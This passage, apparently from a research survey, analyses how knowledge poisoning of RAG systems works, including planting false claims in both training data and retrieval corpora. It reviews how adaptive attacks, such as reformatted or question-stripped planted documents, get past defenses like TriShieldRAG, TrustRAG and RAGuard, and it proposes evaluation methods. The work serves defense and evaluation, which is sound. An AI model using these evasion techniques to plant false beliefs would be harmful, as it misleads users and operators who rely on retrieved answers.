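In the earlier odds illustration, a reader starting at 9 to 1 for the truth gives the false answer a probability of 25% after one planted document. If planted training text has moved the starting odds to 2 to 1 against the truth, the false answer has a probability of 67% before the reader sees any document. One planted document, again with a factor of 3, moves the odds to 6 to 1 against the truth and raises the probability of the false answer to 86%.

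The attacker also gains from weakening the model's belief, even without reversing it. The table lists the probability of the false answer for four starting points.

| Starting odds for the truth | No documents | One planted | One planted, one honest | One planted, two honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
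| 1 to 2 | 67% | 86% | 67% | 40% |

Cutting the starting odds by a factor of three has the same effect as adding one planted document to every search on the subject. Going from 9:1 to 1:2 cuts the odds by a factor of 18, which is equivalent to adding between two and three documents. The change in odds takes up no places in the top-k, so a vote or a cluster filter can't detect it.

The 86% figure also comes from counting the same evidence twice. If the reader accounted for the memory and the page coming from one author, the page would add nothing and the false answer would stay at 67%. A model normally can't make this correction because it has no record of which page it learned a claim from.

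Tian and Rizoiu measured how far a belief can weaken without reversing, using capitals that their smallest model still ranked correctly after training on 500 false statements per country. The true capital's lead over the false one had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 nats per token, meaning that the true name went from about 100 million times as likely per token as the false one to 1.16 times as likely. If the reader started with those final odds, one planted document would give the false answer a probability of 72%. A direct question would not have exposed the problem, yet these capitals accounted for 26 of the 63 game rounds in which the model's choice switched from the true capital to the planted one.

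Real documents don't all shift a model by the same factor, so the illustration shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier experiments. Models kept their own answer 47% of the time in one, where researchers had swapped a name in a passage, and followed a fluent false passage 96% of the time in the other.

### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have planted the same claim in both a model's training data and its retrieval corpus and then measured the effect on a defended system. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closest in *ConflictBank*, where they continued pretraining small open models on 1.06 billion tokens that mixed facts from Wikidata with altered versions. When a third of the text conflicted with the facts, the share of original answers fell by 41.5% in Llama-2-7B and by 37.6% in Mistral-7B.

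When Su and colleagues put a true passage before the question, the models gave the original answer however much conflicting text they had trained on. They conclude that retrieval can make up for a corrupted memory. They also poisoned both the training data and the context by giving a retrained Qwen1.5-4B a false passage, alone or beside a true one. But the model read the passages directly, with no search and no defense. The questions were multiple-choice, and only some of the altered claims were misinformation; others concerned future dates or people with the same name.

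Slocum and colleagues also found that retrieved evidence can override false claims implanted by fine-tuning. When a simulated web search returned a detailed true account, the models' belief in the false claims fell substantially. For most kinds of claim, a false account changed the beliefs of unaltered models about as often as a true account changed those of the fine-tuned ones. The same text had more effect as a web result than in a system prompt or a user message. The simulated results covered every part of the claim, which few real pages would do.

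These results suggest that an undefended system could resist a poisoned memory better than one with a prior-based defense. The undefended model often follows the honest documents, whereas the defense may discount them because they contradict the model's memory. In one example, AstuteRAG let four honest documents override a mistaken memory, but no retrieved document supported the mistake.

According to the survey *Conflicts in Texts (2025)*, models readily follow a single document but lean toward their own memory when they read evidence on both sides. Su and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 models. *One Shot Dominance (2025)*, which introduced the AuthChain attack, treats this preference for memory as an obstacle for a planted document. If pretraining had poisoned the model's memory, the same preference would help the attacker, though these studies tested only models whose memories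 had not been poisoned.

Models also treat a claim planted in training differently from one they only read in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave false facts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When a fact was only in the prompt, the model often answered as if it were true but almost always named the prompt as its source. Models trained on 10,000 documents about the fact stated it as their own knowledge and were more likely to keep it when a user objected.

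Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the models' internal states into words. Terms such as "false" and "mistaken" were much more common when the original model handled a false fact from the prompt than when a model repeated the fact it had trained on. A detector that looks for such doubt might therefore catch a planted document but miss the same claim once the model has learned it in training.

Two other attacks combine training with retrieval, but they poison different parts of the system and don't change what the model remembers about a fact. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trains the retriever so that trigger phrases in a question bring up planted documents, and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. With the small open model Vicuna on Natural Questions, triggered questions produced exactly the attacker's answer 90% of the time, compared with 5% for a clean system.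 *RAGLeak* (2026) instead fine-tunes the language model, without changing the retriever or documents, so that a trigger makes the model output the retrieved private text in encoded form.

*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need (2026)* tests models that retrieve documents from their own pretraining data. Retrieving those documents raised an exact-match score from 30.8 to 40.0. The study planted no poisoned documents, and the gain may come simply from having the answer in the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether training on a page makes a model rely on it more.

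The table sets out the evidence for each link in the combined attack.

| Link | Closest measurement | What remains assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text enters a training corpus | Graf and colleagues: 0.13% of pages, for comments | That other kinds of page and other developers' filters give similar rates |
| It weakens or reverses the model's memory | Churina and colleagues, Tian and Rizoiu | That doses an attacker could achieve are enough in a large model |
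| A page with the same claim is retrieved | Guerra and colleagues' planted pages | That the page, or another like it, still ranks well after the model's release |
| The model favors documents that match its memory | Su and colleagues | That planted memories work like ordinary ones |
| The defense rejects true documents | *CamoDocs*: TrustRAG removed 91% of the documents on unfamiliar questions | That a false memory has the same effect as a missing one |

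### Waiting for the next training run

The retrieval half of the attack can begin as soon as a search engine indexes the page. The training half has to wait until a crawler copies the page, a developer builds a corpus from that crawl, and a model trained on the corpus reaches users. The training half therefore suits lasting claims better than breaking news, which people may have stopped asking about by then. The delay also gives reliable sites time to publish corrections, which can enter the same corpus and later compete in search results, though there may be no corrections on subjects that no reliable site covers.

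The attacker can't know in advance which pages a developer will keep. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker with no control over crawling or filtering, who can only make inclusion more or less likely. Even after the model's release, a false answer wouldn't prove that the planted text caused it, and later training may have erased the effect. The attacker still loses little if the pretraining attack fails, because the same pages can mislead systems that search the web.

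There are no good estimates of what the combined attack would cost. Hosting text is cheap, but the sites have to stay indexed and off blocklists until the model is in use. The Pravda network already publishes at the scale this attack would need, though no audit has shown that it changed what models learned in training.

Poisoned retrieval results are also easier to undo than poisoned pretraining data. Deleting a planted page removes it from the results once the index updates, but archives may keep the old copy, and a model that has already trained on it doesn't change. The operator may therefore be left with a model that has learned the false claim and no obvious sign of where it came from.

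### Comparing models and pages from different dates

A model whose training ended before the campaign can't have learned the planted claim from it. If an older and a newer model give different answers about something that can't have changed, such as a birthplace, that is a reason to look further. Different answers about who runs a company may only mean that the newer model is up to date.

Most disagreements will have causes other than poisoning. Suppose that one question in 10,000 concerns a planted claim, and that two clean versions of a model disagree on 5% of questions about fixed facts. Even if the comparison catches every planted claim, it also flags about 500 unaffected questions for each one. It is therefore better for checking a single doubtful answer than for searching all questions for poison.

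An operator could also have the older model write the memory passage and let the newer one read the documents. In the illustration, this restores the starting odds of 9 to 1, so one planted document again gives the false answer a probability of only 25%. But the older model doesn't know about recent events and may reject true updates. The operator must also know roughly when the campaign began, and the older model must still be available.

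Anyone with access to both models' parameters could compare their internal activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences (2025)* reports that differences in activations reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. Its tests include models trained on about 40,000 synthetic documents for a single false fact. A full new training run changes a model's knowledge of many subjects, so the trace of one planted claim would probably be much harder to find.

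A corpus snapshot from before the campaign offers evidence that the planted pages couldn't have affected. If the model starts with odds of 1 to 2 for the truth and reads one planted document, two honest pages from the snapshot raise the probability of the truth to 60%, and three raise it to 82%. Su and colleagues' finding that a true passage restored the original answer gives this approach some support, but no published study appears to have tested it.

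The system would have to avoid rejecting the older pages when they conflict with its poisoned memory. RobustRAG's keyword count would do this better than TrustRAG's conflict check. A snapshot can't confirm anything that happened after its date. It is also little help with an obscure subject that has no older pages, since they would be missing whether the information was new and true or newly made up.

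### Asking models from several vendors

Models from different vendors may have learned from the same web pages, so their answers to the same question may not be independent. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other public training corpora. Commercial developers rarely disclose their full training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the corpora overlap.

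Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of having learned a planted claim. If these chances are independent, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two have learned it, so a majority vote removes most of the risk. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the claim enters a crawl all three models share, and that each model then independently has a 50% chance of learning it. Each model's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least two have learned it is now also 10%, so the vote is no safer than asking one model.

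Disagreement between models is still a useful warning sign in this example. When one model has learned the false claim, at least one of the other two gives a different answer 75% of the time, because developers filter and train on the shared text differently. If the attacker gets enough text into the crawl that almost every model learns the claim, the models will nearly always agree, and disagreement will rarely reveal the attack.

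The operator also has to ask the models without showing them the retrieved documents, because planted pages could mislead models that would answer correctly from memory. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2025)* notes that combining answers from several language models can fail when planted texts dominate the documents given to all of them.

A curated reference, such as the knowledge graph Alber and colleagues used to check medical answers, is less likely to share the error than another model trained on the web. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the graph caught 91.9% of harmful answers and that 81.3% of its flags were correct.

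## Testing a defense against attackers who know how it works

TriShieldRAG screens documents before they enter the corpus, re-ranks the retrieved ones by estimated trustworthiness, and has models from three vendors vote on the answer. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *TriShieldRAG* that their defense cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ from 79% to 1%. When they changed only the formatting of the planted documents, all 500 documents they tested passed the screen. The attack then succeeded on 62% of questions, compared with 56% for a system with no defense.

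The re-ranking and the vote didn't make up for the failed screen, because both relied on the same planted documents. When nearly everything the models read was false, their agreement score reached 0.96 and the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. The attacker only needed to know how the screen worked and never queried the system.

Researchers who protect image classifiers from slightly altered pictures have had the same experience for years. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing such defenses soon turn out to be wrong, largely because security is hard to evaluate.

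### Planning the test

A fair test of a RAG defense needs four decisions:

1. State the defense's assumption as a condition on the retrieved documents, as Quan and colleagues do for RAGSentinel. One of their conditions is that fewer than half of the documents are planted.
2. Finish the defense, then build the attack that breaks the condition. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified. If the designers then change the defense, they need a new attack.
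3. Fix the attacker's budget and knowledge. The budget includes the number of planted documents, the number of drafts the attacker can choose from and the number of queries to the system. Knowledge includes the defense's method and settings, and whether the attacker can see which documents it removed.
4. Report results for every budget, from no planted documents up to the point where the defense fails.

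Testing a defense against every possible number of planted documents can expose a wrong assumption. Mohanty and colleagues had calculated that their re-ranking and voting would work until half of the retrieved documents were planted. The measured limits on three corpora were 21%, 25% and 56%. When one of five retrieved documents was planted, the attack succeeded 13% of the time, and when two were planted, it succeeded 42% of the time.

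An attack can fail because the search never returns the planted document, and such a failure is not evidence that the defense works. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) therefore counts an altered document as a successful attack only if the search still returns it, it still makes the false claim, and it passes the filter.

Reporting a separate average success rate for each attack can understate the danger. If three attacks each succeed on a different 10 of 100 questions, each has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who can find the right one for each question succeeds on 30%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring the best attack on each input. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the evaluator should rerun the chosen attacks so that lucky successes don't count.

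### A test for each assumption

| Assumption | Defenses that rely on it | Test that challenges it | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest majority | RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, RAGSentinel | Raise the number of planted documents from one to the whole top-k | Attack success at each number, and how many honest documents answer the question |
| Dissimilar honest documents | RAGDefender, GuardRAG, TrustRAG's cluster filter | Add honest paraphrases of the correct answer, with no attacker | Honest documents deleted, and accuracy |
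| Informative prior | AstuteRAG, TrustRAG's memory check | Use questions the model gets wrong without documents | Results separated by what the model knew |
| Clear conflict | AstuteRAG, TrustRAG's memory check, SR-DCR | Move the false answer step by step toward the model's own | Attack success at each distance, and true documents rejected |
| Honest prior | AstuteRAG, TrustRAG's memory check, SR-DCR | Train the model on a false claim, then retrieve planted and honest documents about it | Accuracy with and without the defense |

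No published survey appears to count how many defenses researchers have tested on no-prior questions, near-prior falsehoods or a poisoned prior. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations and recorded how each one built its planted documents and whether it reported false positives, but not the model's prior knowledge.

Few such tests are known. SR-DCR was tested on questions the model couldn't answer and on false answers at several distances from the truth, but none very close to it. Pham and Tran's method was also tested on questions the model couldn't answer. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG were tested on RealtimeQA, where Mistral-7B knew few of the answers, so the test was close to one with no prior knowledge. No one appears to have tested a defense on a model whose own knowledge had been poisoned.

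### Four answers to every question

In *Prevented is Not Protected* (October 2026), Dahal and Xiong introduce a procedure called Aligned RAG Evaluation. For each question, they save four answers, using clean and poisoned search results, each with and without the defense. The model and the attacker's target answer stay the same across all four. They tested 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from NQ, mainly with Llama-3-8B reading five passages.

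Let $r$ be the share of answers that contain the attacker's answer, with $c$ for clean results, $p$ for poisoned ones, 0 for no defense and 1 for the defense. If the defense prevents a share $P$ of these answers and introduces a share $J$ that weren't there before, then

$$N = P - J = r_{p0} - r_{p1}, \qquad H = r_{c1} - r_{c0}.$$

$N$ is the net benefit under attack, and $H$ is any increase the defense causes on clean results. The table gives the counts for TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, scored by string matching.

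| Search results | No defense | TrustRAG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 of the attacker's answers and introduced 20, so $N$ is zero. Comparing the two attack success rates would show no change, even though the outcome flipped on 40 questions. Counting only blocked attacks would make it look as if TrustRAG stopped a third of the attacks. Adding $N$ and $H$, a standard way to compare four conditions, gives 12 points in TrustRAG's favor, but only because TrustRAG made the clean answers look worse.

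These tests use adapted versions of RobustRAG and TrustRAG, not exact reproductions. Small software faults can also change the results. An early version of the test code saved only the first line of each answer from RobustRAG's keyword method, so it counted 23 successful attacks on HotpotQA with one planted passage and 26 with five. After Dahal and Xiong recovered the full answers, the counts rose to 60 and 91.

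### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that had flipped. Of the 20 preventions, 16 were genuine, but only six of the 20 introductions were genuine. The other 14 answers mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The table compares its counts, out of 100 questions, with those from string matching. "Caution" is a prompt that warns the model about unreliable evidence.

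| Dataset | Planted | Scoring | No defense | RobustRAG, keywords | Caution | TrustRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 1 | String | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| HotpotQA | 1 | Judge | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | String | 96 | 91 | 94 | 32 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | Judge | 77 | 58 | 76 | 9 |
| NQ | 1 | String | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| NQ | 1 | Judge | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| NQ | 5 | String | 92 | 82 | 92 | 14 |
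| NQ | 5 | Judge | 59 | 47 | 65 | 2 |

With one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG appears not to help when scored by string matching, but it cuts endorsements from 35 to 11. With one planted passage on NQ, TrustRAG and RobustRAG switch ranks depending on the scoring rule. String matching penalizes TrustRAG most because its long answers discuss conflicting evidence. The warning prompt increased endorsements on both datasets when one passage was planted.

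The judge isn't fully reliable. In a blind check of 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators on 64 of the 69 endorsement labels where it gave a definite yes or no, but it was uncertain about 26 others. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, it was uncertain about 9 undefended answers and 10 of TrustRAG's. Even if all 19 were endorsements, TrustRAG would have reduced the number of endorsements from 44 to 21.

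### A detector that works at only one budget

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system abstain when the retrieval scores show an unusual pattern. They set the threshold so that a detector would flag about 1% of clean results. On HotpotQA, a detector based on the gap between scores caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five.

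A single planted passage probably stands out because it scores much higher than the clean ones. When all five passages are planted, their scores are similar. On NQ, the same detector caught 32 of 64 attacks with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five. On HotpotQA, no detector caught more than 4 of the 96 attacks, even with the threshold loosened to flag 20% of clean results. A test with only one planted passage would have greatly overstated how well this detector works.

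### False answers that need an honest passage

Most planted passages in these tests work alone. On HotpotQA, a single planted passage by itself reproduced 57 of the 60 attacks that succeeded with one planted passage and all 96 that succeeded with five. Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge probe tests for attacks that work only when the model combines a planted passage with an honest one. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born. An honest page names the director, and the planted passage gives that person a false birthplace without mentioning the film.

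Let $A$ be the honest passages the attack needs, $B$ the planted ones and $\mathcal{H}$ the other retrieved passages. The model answers from $A+B+\mathcal{H}$, $A+\mathcal{H}$, $B+\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{H}$ alone. If it gives the false answer only with $A+B+\mathcal{H}$, it must have combined $A$ and $B$.

The model gave the false answer to 27 of 311 HotpotQA questions, but only seven of those cases met this condition. In 17 of the 27, a planted passage was enough by itself. With a 70-billion-parameter model, no cases met the condition. These numbers are low partly because the search returned both the honest and the planted passage for only 149 questions.

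Reading passages separately should block such attacks, and RobustRAG's keyword method did stop six of the seven. But it also introduced 11 false answers elsewhere, by string matching, so the total number of false answers fell only from 27 to 25. TrustRAG also stopped six of the seven but ended with 37 false answers.

### What 100 questions can show

Eleven of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed used 100 target questions per dataset. A result from so few questions has a wide margin of error, which the Wilson interval estimates. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% interval is

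$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Successful attacks | Measured rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 8.3% to 12.0% |

If one defense lets 5 attacks through and another lets 10 through, on separate sets of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points, so the two defenses could be equally good. Testing both on the same questions can give a narrower interval. On the 77 NQ questions where Dahal and Xiong's judge gave a definite verdict on both defenses, TrustRAG's endorsement rate was 14 points lower than RobustRAG's, with an interval from 4 to 24 points.

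The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Dahal and Xiong's questions share planted passages in groups of ten, so they resampled whole groups to calculate intervals for differences. Repeating a test five times on the same 100 questions reduces the noise from the model's varying answers but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

### Thirteen attacks against seven defenses

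Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers seven attacks that aim for a particular false answer and six that make the system refuse to answer. Three of those six work only when a question contains a trigger. The benchmark uses GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers, which avoids the problem with string matching. The table gives success rates on NQ for four of the attacks, and its last column gives accuracy under the PoisonedRAG attack.

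| Defense | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Planted command | Forced refusal | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 88% | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 93% | 88% | 25% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 41% | 7% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 42% | 8% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 28% | 53% | 43% |
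| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 68% |

The seventh defense, another simple filter, did no better than the perplexity filter. TrustRAG did best by a wide margin, but its cluster filter works best when planted texts fill nearly all of the top five places, as they did here. RobustRAG often did better in the DenialRAG study, which planted only one document per question.

Even with thirteen attacks, the tests leave some of the assumptions uncovered. Zhang and colleagues list whether each attacker knows the database, the retriever, the language model and the target questions, but not whether the attacker knows the defense. The attackers can write only to the retrieval corpus, so none of the tests involves a model whose own knowledge has been poisoned. The questions come from standard datasets and aren't sorted by what the model already knows.

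### Planted texts that are too easy to spot

A filter can score well by detecting a quirk of the test data. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym found that at least 8 of their 21 evaluations used passages containing the question. On NQ, a check that looked for little more than the exact question caught every planted passage and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of clean ones.

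Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from the planted passages and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of them. RAGuard, the filter from Cheng and colleagues, had missed 19% of the planted passages and now missed 76%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%. TrustRAG's cluster filter went from missing none to missing 7%, but it was more sensitive to passage length. On a medical corpus where the planted passages were much shorter than the clean ones, it caught them all until Kumar and Sahaym matched the lengths, after which it missed 83%.

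These experiments used 40 questions per corpus, one small retriever and, for RAGuard, the researchers' own implementation. They still show that an evaluator should remove obvious cues from the planted texts and include a trivial detector as a baseline.

### Accuracy without an attack, and cost

Twelve of the 21 evaluations do not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defense uses. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on a financial corpus, TrustRAG's cluster filter missed fewer than 1% of planted passages but also removed 66% of the clean ones.

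The table shows Quan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA when the model reads ten documents, along with the number of language model calls per question. Attack success is measured with one planted PoisonedRAG document.

| Defense | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 51% | 1 |
| RobustRAG | 55% | 23% | up to 11 with keywords |
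| AstuteRAG | 71% | 19% | 3 |
| TrustRAG | 71% | 19% | 3 |
| RAGSentinel | 61% | 6% | 1, plus 11 passes through a smaller model |

An operator who rarely faces attacks might prefer AstuteRAG or TrustRAG, which lose less accuracy than RAGSentinel. Model calls differ in length, so an evaluator should also report time. RAGSentinel was about three times as fast as RobustRAG in Quan and colleagues' timings. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) argue that generating several model responses per question is usually impractical in real systems, and they filter documents during the search instead.

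Clean accuracy can be hard to measure. Dahal and Xiong tried to measure it on 200 further questions per dataset, but their judge couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's 200 HotpotQA answers as correct or incorrect, so they concluded that they couldn't tell whether TrustRAG preserves answer quality.

### Who designs the adaptive tests

The designers of a defense usually design its adaptive attacks too, as with the document filters. For example, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model to write attacks against RAGPart and RAGMask. Designers know their system's weak points best, but they have little reason to keep searching once a few attacks have failed. RAGuard held up against Cheng and colleagues' own adaptive attacks, but in Kumar and Sahaym's version, deleting one sentence defeated it.

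Designers can test their own defense with adaptive attacks and still miss the ones that break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defenses for image classifiers and similar models, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked on all 13, so the researchers had to tailor their attacks to each defense. They concluded that this tailoring can't be automated, which limits how well a fixed benchmark can test a defense.

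Some designers report failures of their own defenses. Mohanty and colleagues published the attack that defeated their defense, TriShieldRAG. Kumar and Sahaym built an attacker that could query their detector up to 500 times per document, and 98% of its planted documents got past it.

Independent tests of RAG defenses have mostly used fixed attacks. The benchmark and the DenialRAG study both compared other teams' defenses, but neither tailored its attacks to them. Kumar and Sahaym came closer with edits that target cues several filters depend on, but they applied the same edits to every defense.
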